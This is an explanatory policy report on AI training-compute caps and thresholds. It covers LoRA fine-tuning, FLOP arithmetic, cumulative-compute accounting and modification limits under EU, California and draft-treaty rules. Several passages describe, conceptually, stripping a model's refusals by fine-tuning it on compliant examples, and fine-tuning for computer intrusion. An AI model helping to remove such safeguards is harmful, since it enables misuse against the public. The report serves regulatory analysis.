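# Fine-tuning existing AI models as a way around training caps, and whether penalties at deployment can enforce them

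## What training caps limit, and how a small fine-tune can avoid them

A training cap forbids anyone to make an AI model with more than a stated amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. Governments have so far passed milder laws, which require developers who exceed some number of FLOP to report, test or publish. Outright caps exist only as proposals, mostly from researchers and campaigners who fear that a future model could escape human control or help someone build a weapon. The people who draft such rules mainly have in mind a company that fills a data centre with specialised chips and trains a large model from scratch. Changing an existing model is a much smaller job, which can take a hundred-thousandth of the computation and a few hours on a handful of chips.

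### How developers make a model and then change it

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in many layers. Pre-training is the first and usually the largest training run. The developer starts with random weights, feeds in text in small pieces called tokens (each a word or part of a word), has the model predict the next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts, programming and much else. All later training is called post-training. The simplest kind is fine-tuning, which continues training from the pre-trained weights on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of data. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant and to teach the assistant to refuse certain requests.

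Full fine-tuning changes every weight, which takes a lot of memory. Hu and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, published a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Picture one layer's weights as a table W with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, so 100 million numbers. Beside it the developer puts two thin tables: B, with 10,000 rows and 8 columns, and A, with 8 rows and 10,000 columns. Together they hold 160,000 numbers. (The 8 is the "rank".) Where the layer used to turn an input x into Wx, it now gives

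Wx + BAx

and training touches only A and B. B usually starts at zero, so at the first step the model behaves exactly as it did before. The product BA has the same shape as W, and once training ends the developer can simply add the two, a step that *BaLoRA* (2026) includes in its definition of the method. What comes out is an ordinary model of the ordinary size, and it runs no slower.

Hu and colleagues cut the number of trainable parameters in GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, by a factor of 10,000 and the memory needed for training to a third. That leaves 17.5 million trainable parameters, which fit in a file of about 35 megabytes at two bytes each. Most people who train adapters have ordinary, lawful purposes. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), for example, is about adapting general models to industrial 3D printing.

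All of this requires access to the weights. A company that keeps them on its own servers can decide who fine-tunes the model and inspect the data they use. Anybody can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and nobody can recall the copies. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025. They accept that no treaty could stop people from using the many that developers will have released openly, but they hope to stop large modifications.

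### Why regulators count operations

Supporters of caps care about capability, meaning what a model can do. Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the finished system, but that nobody can confidently predict those before training.

A developer can work out compute, the total number of operations, in advance from the size of the model and the amount of data. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out that companies estimate it carefully anyway, since a leading run can occupy tens of thousands of chips and cost millions of dollars. The firms that rent out the chips can also check the figure without seeing the model's design or its data.

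European legislators reasoned in much the same way. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better only once it is on the market, and training compute is one relevant approximation in the meantime. *Recital 112*, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, gives a developer two weeks to notify the authorities after a model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The legislators thought such early notice reasonable because developers have to allocate the compute upfront.

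The usefulness of a compute threshold depends on scaling laws, which are curves fitted to past models. They show a model's prediction error falling steadily as pre-training compute grows. Lower error tends to go with more ability, and more ability with more risk. None of these relationships is exact, and Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, still call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They also note that the curves relate performance to pre-training compute, not fine-tuning compute. So the strongest argument for counting operations applies to models trained from scratch, and it doesn't carry over to a fine-tune just because the unit is the same.

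### Caps forbid, thresholds trigger duties

A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which developers take on duties but may still train. Writers sometimes confuse it with a cap, which bans training above a limit. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent training above a limit, but they describe 10^25 FLOP as an "initial ceiling" in other people's proposals, where crossing it brings higher scrutiny. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, nevertheless list 10^25 as the 2025 paper's strict limit, above which training is illegal. Their list also includes a cap of 10^24 from Scher and colleagues and caps of 10^27 from *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025). Aguirre's proposal would also require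 American companies to register any training run above 10^25.

The laws all set compute thresholds. In the European Union, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. That figure survived this year's amendments to the AI Act and was still in the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page as of 27 July 2026. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 in 2023, but President Trump revoked the order on taking office. California then adopted the same number in Senate Bill 53, which has been in effect since January 2026, according to the National Law Review. The bill, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers above the threshold to publish a transparency report and notify the state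 of serious safety incidents. The largest must also publish a safety framework. Developers do not need permission to train. New York and Illinois use California's figure, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

| Rule | Training compute (FLOP) | What happens above it | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk; testing and reporting duties | In force |
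| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Reporting duties | Revoked |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Publishing and reporting duties | In force |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | Ban | Proposal |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | Ban, on Koopmanschap and Barten's reading | Proposal |
| *Keep the Future Human*; *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | Ban | Proposals |

The strictest cap is one-thousandth of the loosest, and developers have already trained models with more compute than it allows. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 x 10^24 FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues. Maldonado writes that xAI's Grok 3 became the first model to exceed 10^26 FLOP in February 2025.

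### The arithmetic of a small fine-tune

The usual estimate of training compute is

training FLOP = 6 x parameters x tokens

The 6 has a simple origin. For each token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, which is 2 operations. Working backwards from the error to a correction for every weight takes about twice as many, so 4 more. (Some models send each token through only part of their weights, and for those only the part in use counts.)

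Pre-training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 x 10^11 FLOP per token, or 6 x 10^24 FLOP in total. This is a realistic size for a training run, since OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about 5 x 10^24 FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues. Fine-tuning the model on 100 million tokens, roughly the text of 750 long books, takes 6 x 10^19 FLOP, which is one hundred-thousandth of the compute used in pre-training.

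Dividing a training run's total FLOP by the hardware's speed in FLOP per second gives the time it takes. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, peaks at about 990 trillion FLOP per second, so 16 of them reach about 1.6 x 10^16. At that rate the fine-tune takes a little over an hour. Real runs get perhaps a third to a half of the peak, so two to three hours is a fairer estimate. The same 16 chips would need about twelve years at peak speed to do the pre-training.

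Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024, assuming rather optimistic rental rates. At that price, the pre-training run would cost $4.2 million and the fine-tune $42, excluding staff, data and failed attempts.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also sets its limit at 16 chips, requiring any cluster larger than 16 H100s or equivalent to be in a monitored facility. Smaller clusters (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) may stay outside, and training runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval. These limits work well enough against someone who trains a model from scratch, since Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips would take two years to reach the 10^24 FLOP cap. But the example fine-tune uses 0.6 percent of the compute that the treaty leaves free of oversight, and it is also far below the treaty's separate, lower limit for modifying existing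 models.

Adapters matter here mostly because they save memory. They also save some computation, perhaps a third, because the developer doesn't have to calculate corrections for the frozen weights. A common set-up for full fine-tuning keeps around 16 bytes in memory for each parameter, which is 1,600 gigabytes for the example model, while sixteen H100s have 1,280. Hu and colleagues cut the memory requirement for GPT-3 to a third. The same reduction here would bring it to about 530 gigabytes, which fits easily.

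### Three routes that people confuse

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) repeats a finding from earlier work that fine-tuning an existing model is one way to get strong capabilities while staying below a compute threshold. This is true, but "fine-tuning" here can mean at least three things, and a remedy for one may have no effect on another.

**Continued pre-training.** A developer can continue pre-training and call it fine-tuning. Training the example model on another trillion tokens takes 6 x 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the compute of the original run. Sixteen H100s would need more than a year at peak, so in practice the developer needs a much bigger cluster, and whatever helps inspectors find large training runs should help them find this one. A tenth is also well above the usual figure for fine-tuning, which Heim and Koessler put at around 1 percent of pre-training compute, with a maximum of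 about 14 percent if one small robotics model at 200 percent is excluded. This route is largely a problem of definitions, which Scher and colleagues address by counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward for good results) as part of a training run.

**A small fine-tune for a prohibited ability.** The 100-million-token run is harder to deal with. Suppose the data consist of worked examples from a field that some rule prohibits, such as breaking into computer networks. The model may learn to do something it could not do before. Or it may have learned most of the relevant knowledge in pre-training, and the examples only make it do reliably what it used to do one time in twenty. The two cases look alike from outside. Experiments are needed to find out how much a model can gain from so little training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates of a gain equivalent to up to 5 to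 20 times the training compute, but these cover post-training methods in general, not just fine-tunes this small.

**Removing refusals.** The third route uses abilities the model already has. The original developer trained the model to refuse certain requests, and someone else fine-tunes it on examples of complying with them. Ansari finds that fine-tuning removes the safeguards inside a model, although controls on the platform that serves it can persist. Those controls don't apply to someone who runs downloaded weights on their own machines. Measuring training compute doesn't help detect the change either, because the total rises only from 6 x 10^24 to 6.00006 x 10^24 FLOP.

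A cap on training base models can indirectly prevent this last case, the removal of a model's refusals, by stopping the model from being made. It comes too late for models people have already downloaded.

Rules meant to cover small fine-tunes have to specify what they count. The fine-tune in the example uses 6 x 10^19 FLOP by itself, which is below every figure in the table. If the base model's compute is included, as *Keep the Future Human* proposes, the total exceeds the strictest cap but stays under the European threshold. Regulators could instead assess what the modified model can do, but that brings back the problem that led them to choose compute.

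Governments also have to decide when to enforce the rules. They can act before training, by controlling chips; before release, by testing models; or after someone has used a model or passed it on, through fines, damages and prison. With penalties after the fact, authorities don't have to notice a three-hour fine-tuning job on 16 chips. But such penalties work only if authorities can catch the person responsible and that person cared beforehand about the risk of being punished.

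## Counting all the compute in a model's history

Suppose a country bans training above 10^24 FLOP but counts each training run separately. A developer trains a model with 9 x 10^23 FLOP, then starts another run of the same size from the saved weights. After ten runs, the developer has a model made with 9 x 10^24 FLOP, nine times the limit, and has broken no law. Ten companies could do the same by passing the weights from one to the next. The obvious fix is cumulative accounting, adding up all the compute that went into the weights, whoever paid for it.

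Supporters of caps have another reason to count all the compute, which is that a fine-tuned model usually keeps most of its base model's abilities. If a regulator recorded only the 6 x 10^19 FLOP of the example fine-tune and left out the 6 x 10^24 used to train its base model, the regulator could no longer use the number to guess at the model's abilities.

### Tracing a model's ancestry

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, gives the fullest definition in the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*. He defines the "compute causal graph" of a single model output, such as one answer to a question, as all the digital computations whose results could have changed that output had they been different. Anyone counting the compute may leave out a computation only if they have a clear reason to think the output did not depend on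 it.

The graph therefore includes the compute used to train the model and prepare its data, as well as the compute used to produce the answer. If a second AI model wrote some of the data, the graph also includes the compute used to train the second model and any model that wrote data for the second model. Aguirre stops tracing where a human "has provided a significant change to the input".

Training compute is the total for the network itself, before anyone uses it. For a fine-tuned model this comes to

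total = base model + fine-tune + preparation of the fine-tuning data

For a model trained from scratch on human writing, the total is the figure that developers normally report. For a distilled model, where a "student" learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher", the total is the compute of both models. It excludes compute used for versions that the developer tried and rejected based on human judgement.

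In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the same work, Aguirre argues that an international limit has to be hard and as unambiguous as possible, or countries could not verify it. He wants a standards body to write the accounting rules. Developers would at first send in good-faith estimates every quarter, and eventually attach a cryptographic certificate of the total to every output. (The chapter applies the 10^27 FLOP cap to everything behind an output, including the computing done to produce it, while the appendixes apply the same number to training alone.)

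David Dalrymple's earlier proposal, "Compute Thresholds," on the AI Alignment Forum's *Compute Governance* page, was motivated by concern about accidents during training. He suggested two compute limits. Inspectors would watch any run above the lower limit and could pause it, while runs above the higher limit would need special permission. A run's size would include every computation in its causal history back to before September 2021. He specifically lists base models and any models that may have generated training data.

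Tracing the inputs of every input could go on forever, so Dalrymple adds a safe harbour. A developer who starts from random numbers and trains only on data that provably existed before September 2021 has nothing further to count. He presumably chose that date because very little text from before then came from large language models. Someone fine-tuning a recent model can't use the safe harbour, because the model's weights are neither random nor old enough. Read literally, though, the rule would cover a fine-tune of GPT-2, whose weights OpenAI published in 2019.

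Each way of deciding where to stop tracing compute has a weakness. Suppose a chatbot writes 10,000 worked examples and a person corrects one line in each. Aguirre's definition leaves it unclear whether those corrections are a "significant change", which would exclude the chatbot's training compute from the total. Dalrymple's cutoff date is exact, but the share of useful data from before it shrinks every year.

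### What "cumulative" means in law

The threshold in Article 51 of the EU AI Act already applies to "cumulative" computation. The article doesn't define the term, but under Recital 111, part of the explanatory preamble, it covers all the computation a developer uses to make a model more capable before deploying it. The recital's examples include fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data as well as pre-training.

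The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which do not bind the courts, say developers should generally count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. If they generate 100 samples of training text and keep the best 10, they count the compute used to generate all 100. If they start from existing weights, they also count the compute that went into those weights, so a fine-tuned model's total includes its base model's total.

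The Commission differs from Aguirre in what it excludes. Developers need not count the compute used to train a teacher model for distillation, or to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, since it may be impossible to tell such data from other public text. They can also leave out safety testing and experiments that only taught the staff something. So the Commission counts the compute used to train earlier models whose weights a model builds on, but mostly leaves out compute that contributed only through training data.

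There is a good reason to treat training on a model's answers differently from copying its weights. Suppose someone takes a small model trained with 10^23 FLOP and fine-tunes it on a thousand answers from a chatbot trained with 10^26 FLOP. On Aguirre's definition, the fine-tuned model's total is just over 10^26 FLOP, because a different chatbot would have given different answers. But a thousand answers can transfer only a small fraction of the chatbot's abilities, while a copy of its weights transfers all of them.

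California's Senate Bill 53, as reproduced by AGORA, also counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification toward the 10^26 operations that define a "frontier model". A fine-tuned version of a model made with 2 x 10^26 FLOP is therefore a frontier model too. The bill does not mention synthetic data or teacher models.

The duties, however, fall only on a "frontier developer", meaning someone who "has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" as the definition of a frontier model requires. On the natural reading, someone who downloads the model and fine-tunes it with 10^20 FLOP has no duties. The definitions may change, because the legislature told California's Department of Technology to recommend updates by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether people can work out in advance if the law covers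 them, and whether outsiders can check the answer.

Europe takes a similar approach. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who fine-tunes a model takes on a provider's obligations only in exceptional circumstances, when the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. Both jurisdictions use cumulative compute to classify models but exempt most people who modify them. This works for a threshold that triggers testing and reporting, because the original developer has already done both. It would not work for a ban, because fine-tuning would remain legal for anyone who was exempt.

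### Disagreements about what to add

Researchers writing practical accounting rules disagree about how to count the base model. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count nearly everything a developer spends, including on failed versions and on training teacher models. They worry that developers will shift work into whatever category is exempt. Their example is DeepSeek-V3. The company reported direct costs of under $6 million for it, but left out the development of R1, the stronger model V3 had learned from.

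But they exempt any open model that a developer obtains free from somebody else, because the compute behind open models is often impossible to find out and because everyone already has these models, which makes them a "zero-effort floor" for what people can do. An outsider who fine-tunes the example model would therefore report only 6 x 10^19 FLOP, far below any proposed cap.

Casper and colleagues point out that a company might exploit the exemption by publishing a half-trained model and then continuing to train it. They suggest counting the compute used for anything the same developer released within, say, the previous six months, and treating formal partners as one developer. This would stop a single company or partnership from using the ten-run scheme, but unrelated developers could still build on each other's open releases.

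In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues count any computation that directly updates the final model's parameters, plus any that creates training material tailored to the model in its current state. They exclude everything else, including computation used for discarded versions and for synthetic data that could serve another model equally well. They acknowledge that excluding such synthetic data is in some tension with Recital 111.

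Their best example of why to look beyond the training step is AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 x 10^13 FLOP, and training on that move took about 10^11, so counting only the training would miss more than 99 percent of the compute. A fine-tuner could also use far more compute to generate data than to train on it. At AlphaGo Zero's ratio, generating the data for the example fine-tune would take about 3 x 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100 chips could do in only about 24 days at peak speed.

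The table shows how each set of rules would treat the main ingredients. The totals assume that people wrote the fine-tuning data.

| Rules | Open base model made by someone else | Training of a teacher model | AI-generated data | Total for the example (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the Future Human | Counts | Counts | Counts | 6.00006 x 10^24 |
| European Commission guidelines | Counts | Exempt | Counts unless public | 6.00006 x 10^24 |
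| SB 53 | Counts | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | 6.00006 x 10^24 |
| Erben and colleagues | Counts | Exempt | Exempt if reusable | About 6 x 10^24 |
| Casper and colleagues | Exempt | Counts if the developer trained it | Counts if the developer made or bought it | 6 x 10^19 |

### The example under a cap

Under any of the first four sets of rules, a plain 10^24 FLOP cap forbids the example fine-tune. The base model is already six times over the limit, so any further training breaks the law, even a single step on a thousand tokens. That step takes 6 x 10^14 FLOP, which one H100 can do in less than a second. Training an adapter would also be illegal, however small the file, because nobody could have trained it without the base model.

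Counting all the compute therefore closes the gap in theory, but it also makes everyone who modifies a large model a violator. A hospital that teaches the model its own terminology breaks the cap, and so does a manufacturer that adapts it to 3D printing or a volunteer who retrains it to refuse dangerous requests after someone else has removed its refusals. Casper and colleagues would let developers leave out work that only reduces risks to society, so as not to discourage it. That wouldn't help the volunteer, because the total is already over the limit before the volunteer starts.

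Raising the cap gives the opposite result. The example total is 0.6 percent of Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP, so people could fine-tune the model for computer intrusion, or remove its refusals, without coming near the cap. A cumulative cap either permits all small fine-tunes of a given model or forbids them all, depending on how much compute went into the base model, so no cap can separate the dangerous ones from the rest.

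Aguirre did not design his scheme to find jobs as small as the one in the example, which uses sixteen H100s. His stricter hardware checks start with linked clusters that can perform 10^18 FLOP per second, or about a thousand H100s. If a government adopted a lower cap with similar checks, companies with legal departments would stop fine-tuning large models, but a malicious person working privately could carry on much as before.

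### Unknown, old and mixed ancestors

Adding the base model's compute requires knowing how much was used. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, charts the training compute of comparable models and lists the guesses behind the chart. For Qwen3.5, a family of Chinese models, the report assumes 36 trillion training tokens, the figure the developer gave for the previous generation, and notes that the amount could be larger. The estimates also cover different training stages for different models.

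Counting earlier training compute matters a good deal when the cap is low, such as 10^24 FLOP. A Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters, if trained on 36 trillion tokens, would have taken 6 x (4 x 10^9) x (3.6 x 10^13), or about 8.6 x 10^23 FLOP. That is just under the cap, so a small fine-tune would be legal. If the model had been trained on 42 trillion tokens, it would be just over the cap and the same fine-tune would be a violation. The person fine-tuning the model has no way to tell which side of the cap it is on.

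Even developers with full records get different compute totals from different methods. Erben and colleagues estimated compute for 23 models, first from model size and data and then from chips and running time, and the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommend reporting both and taking a kind of average. Dalrymple would weight operations by numerical precision, counting a 16-bit multiplication 1.2 times as much as an 8-bit one, while the Commission counts all operations equally.

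A developer can at least account for the compute it used itself. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a model made by continual learning (training an existing model further), uses the Commission's hardware method to give the model's compute for each stage. The report estimates the larger model's compute using chip utilisation rates measured on a smaller one. The rate for the first reinforcement learning stage is 35 percent, plus or minus 16.5 points, so the compute estimate for that stage could be off by nearly half.

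The Commission accepts an error of up to 30 percent, which on the example model is 1.8 x 10^24 FLOP, or 30,000 times the compute of the whole fine-tune. It also asks for figures rounded to two significant digits, so the reported total is 6.0 x 10^24 FLOP both before and after the fine-tune. Such errors are tolerable when the worst outcome is an unnecessary report, but much harder to accept when whether someone has committed an offence depends on the number.

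Models older than the cap raise a different problem. Anyone can already download some models that took more than 10^24 FLOP to train. Lawmakers could exempt these models by counting their past compute as zero, but then a developer could lawfully add almost another 10^24 FLOP to each. Or they could let people run old models but not change them, which brings back the problem of the hospital and the volunteer. Old models would also not become obsolete as quickly as is usual in computing. If the cap works, nobody will publish anything much stronger, so they will remain the best starting point for years.

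Merged models are easier to handle, provided the rules count shared pre-training only once. Suppose two people fine-tune the example model separately and a third averages their weights. Adding the two totals gives 1.2 x 10^25 FLOP, which crosses the EU threshold only because the same pre-training is counted twice. Erben and colleagues count a shared base once, which gives 6.00012 x 10^24. Aguirre's definition gives the same total because it counts a set of computations, and a set can include each computation only once. The Commission tells developers to include the compute behind all the combined weights and doesn't mention overlaps.

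It is harder to decide how much compute to count when a developer combines unrelated models. Erben and colleagues consider a developer who builds ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into a single larger model with specialised parts. They suggest counting only the compute of the largest component, 10^25, instead of the sum, 10^26, because the combination mostly reuses abilities that the parts already had. They admit that a developer could use this rule to hide compute. But for a model made by averaging the weights of separately trained models, they recommend adding up all the compute that the models do not share, even though they think the sum overstates the gain. The two procedures seem too similar to justify different counting rules when the count could decide whether a model is legal.

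Compute is hardest to count when a model inherits it through training data. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a public collection of synthetic training text that took about 4.4 x 10^21 FLOP to produce. That estimate leaves out the calls to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed Google model, which produced training examples for the smaller models that helped write the text. The paper divides the collection's compute among the four models trained on it, so each model's share shrinks whenever someone trains another. The Commission would let an outside developer who uses the collection count none of this compute, because the collection is public. Under Aguirre's definition, the developer would count all of it, and the compute used to train Gemini as well, unless a person had changed the examples enough. Only Google could supply the figure for Gemini's training.

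Cumulative totals also count the original model's compute again for every derivative. If people publish 50,000 fine-tunes of the example model and report a cumulative total for each, the totals add up to 3 x 10^29 FLOP, although only 9 x 10^24 FLOP was actually used. Regulators would receive 50,000 forms with the same number on them. The forms might still be useful as a register of who is modifying what, but that wouldn't require compute figures.

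### Counting only the large run

Given these difficulties, Heim and Koessler would instead count only the large pre-training run. They point out that scaling laws don't cover fine-tuning compute, and argue that including it barely changes the total. They also object that developers, many of them far downstream, fine-tune a popular model again and again, so measuring every version would subject far more people to regulation.

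Heim and Koessler take fine-tuning into account. They say regulators should choose the threshold based on finished products such as ChatGPT, with all their later training, rather than on the raw pre-trained model. They also say testers should fine-tune the base model themselves to find out what it can be made to do. Because people will find better methods after a model is finished, Heim and Koessler suggest a safety buffer of about an order of magnitude. For instance, if regulators think models start to become dangerous at 10^26 FLOP, they could set the threshold at 10^25.

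For the example fine-tune, the two approaches give nearly the same compute total but differ on who is responsible for it. Heim and Koessler would record 6 x 10^24 FLOP, and Aguirre would record 6.00006 x 10^24. Heim and Koessler want the original developer to deal with the regulator once, with new tests periodically or when a new family of models appears. A cumulative cap applies again to each person who changes the weights.

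Defenders of cumulative accounting can reply that the large run reflects less and less of how developers make models. In 2025, Erben and colleagues reported that DeepSeek had spent about 20 percent of R1's compute on post-training, far above Heim and Koessler's usual 1 percent for fine-tuning, and wrote that they would probably not have expected this a year earlier. Heim co-wrote both works, and the later one counts post-training. Counting only the large run also does not address the developer with ten runs, unless regulators treat each continuation as more pre-training, which is cumulative accounting.

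The buffer does have an advantage against small fine-tunes, though. It takes effect when someone trains the base model, in a large data centre where inspectors might notice, so nobody has to detect a three-hour job on 16 chips afterwards. Whether it works depends on how much later training can add to a model's abilities. Heim and Koessler expect post-training to bring steady improvement, but doubt that it will let a model match others pre-trained with orders of magnitude more compute. If they are right, a tenfold margin should cover most general gains. It would not specifically cover the removal of refusals, which lets people use abilities the model already has.

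A buffer also has a large downside when the rule is a ban. Applied to a 10^24 FLOP cap, it would lower the limit to 10^23, which the Commission calls typical for a one-billion-parameter model trained on a lot of data. Heim and Koessler were considering thresholds for reporting and testing, where covering too many models mostly means extra paperwork. They think compute alone should generally not decide which safety measures a developer must take, let alone whether the model may exist.

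Regulators can combine the two methods, using cumulative totals for long continuations and a margin for the small changes that nobody will count. But a margin set today can't cover the large models that people have already downloaded, and a cumulative total leaves regulators to choose between banning every change to those models and allowing every small one. Erben and colleagues ran into a mild form of this problem when they proposed that developers needn't itemise work that adds up to less than 20 percent of the total. They tested the proposal on an open model with 405 billion parameters. Its developers had used about 5 x 10^20 FLOP to train it on pairs of better and worse answers, which raised its average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. That was roughly a hundred-thousandth of the model's 4 x 10^25 FLOP, the same proportion as in the example fine-tune. Erben and colleagues accept that training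 with so little compute can improve particular abilities that matter for safety, and would let regulators ask about it case by case. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators might instead give modifications a limit of their own, as California's legislature tried to do in 2024 with Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed.

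## Setting a separate limit on modifications

A separate limit measures only the compute that someone adds to an existing model. A hospital could then adapt a large model without the original developer's compute putting it over the limit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote such a limit into its draft treaty, the European Commission applies another, two researchers proposed a third for the United States, and California's legislature passed a fourth that the governor vetoed. These limits differ by a factor of 300 for the example model, partly because they have different purposes.

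### A fixed limit in the draft treaty

Besides their 10^24 FLOP cap on training, Scher and colleagues would ban any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP. They define post-training to include all training of a model that existed before the treaty, so a company that resumed pre-training an old model couldn't claim the higher limit.

The treaty leaves up to 10^22 FLOP free of oversight, enough to train the example model on about 17 billion tokens. Training it on about 167 billion tokens would take 10^23 FLOP. A developer using between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The developer would have to show them all the code and data, and could use only techniques on an approved list. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions, for example for medical technology and safety tests.

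Scher and colleagues chose this limit because they think governments can still prevent large changes to released weights, even though nobody can recall the weights themselves. Whether governments can do this is uncertain. By the treaty's own estimate, the 16 H100s that people may keep unmonitored need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, so they would reach the post-training limit in 73 days. They would need two years to reach the main cap, so the lower limit is much easier to break secretly and depends more on people choosing to obey it.

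In a post about the treaty's thresholds, MIRI says the main goal is to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Holding AI at its present level of ability would be a different goal and might require lower limits. The staff set the reporting threshold as high as 10^22 partly to keep hobbyists from breaking the rules by accident. Someone who removes the refusals from a downloaded model is dangerous, but the treaty is mainly meant to prevent a different danger.

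### One third of the original compute

Under the European Commission's guidelines, anyone who modifies another provider's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model if the change significantly alters the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold for such a change is compute equal to one third of what was used to train the original, or 2 x 10^24 FLOP for the example model.

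The Commission chose a share over a fixed number because the same data set takes more compute to train on when the model is larger. The formula for training compute shows why a share avoids this problem:

(6 x parameters x new tokens) / (6 x parameters x original tokens) = new tokens / original tokens

The number of parameters cancels out, so a modifier may in effect use up to a third as much data as the original developer did, whatever the size of the model. For the example model, this is 3.3 trillion tokens.

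The Commission sets fallback limits for modifiers who can neither find out nor estimate how much compute the original model took. If the original model poses systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 x 10^24 FLOP. Otherwise it is a third of 10^23, the amount above which the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose, or about 3.3 x 10^22 FLOP. The example model is below the systemic-risk threshold, so a modifier who knows its compute may use up to 2 x 10^24 FLOP, while one who cannot even estimate it may use only a sixtieth of that. This gives modifiers a reason to work out the original model's compute, but it also penalises them if the developer keeps that information secret.

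The one-third rule never applies to the original developer. The Commission treats everything a developer does to its own model after the large pre-training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle. The developer must therefore keep the documentation up to date and, if the model poses systemic risk, keep assessing that risk, even after a very small change. An outsider can add 30 percent to the compute and have none of these duties. When a customer fine-tunes a model through a company's servers, it may be unclear which of them is the modifier. The Commission suggests looking at who controls the weights.

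Crossing the line is legal, but the new provider generally has to document the change, describe the new training data and have a copyright policy for it. If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks. The Commission puts these duties on the modifier because the original developer couldn't reasonably have foreseen what such a large change would do. All the duties apply only if the modifier supplies the model on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not for payment. Someone who retrains a model for purely private use isn't a provider, however much compute they use.

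Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). But the Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that few modifications may currently reach the one-third threshold, and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking". It says in its FAQ that it wants the vast majority of developers to be able to build on existing models without excessive burden. A spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* gave the same reason, noting that many European businesses modify existing models rather than develop their own.

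### Where the 15 percent figure comes from

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, wanted to close a gap in President Biden's executive order, which didn't make clear whether fine-tuning counted towards its threshold of 10^26 FLOP. They decided against counting all fine-tuning, which the EU does when it classifies models, because fine-tuning adds very little compute, sometimes less than 0.01 percent of the pre-training total, and is extremely common. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, and regulators could hardly track them all.

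They propose to count fine-tuning only when it amounts to "disguised model retraining", which they take to mean that it gives the model new general abilities. To find the smallest amount of compute that could do this, they turn to the scaling law in a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues on the language model Chinchilla. In simplified form, with k a constant, the law is

loss = k x compute^(-0.15)

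where loss is the model's prediction error. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate from the paper that loss varies by about 1 percent (one standard deviation) through chance alone. An improvement of about two standard deviations, or 2 percent, is therefore needed to be 95 percent sure that it is real. The new loss must then be 0.98 times the old one:

(new compute / old compute)^(-0.15) = 0.98

new compute / old compute = 0.98^(-1/0.15) = 0.98^(-6.67) = 1.144

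The model needs 14.4 percent more compute, which is rounded up to 15 percent. Fine-tuning would count towards the threshold only if it used more than this share of the original training compute, whether the developer did it all at once or in stages.

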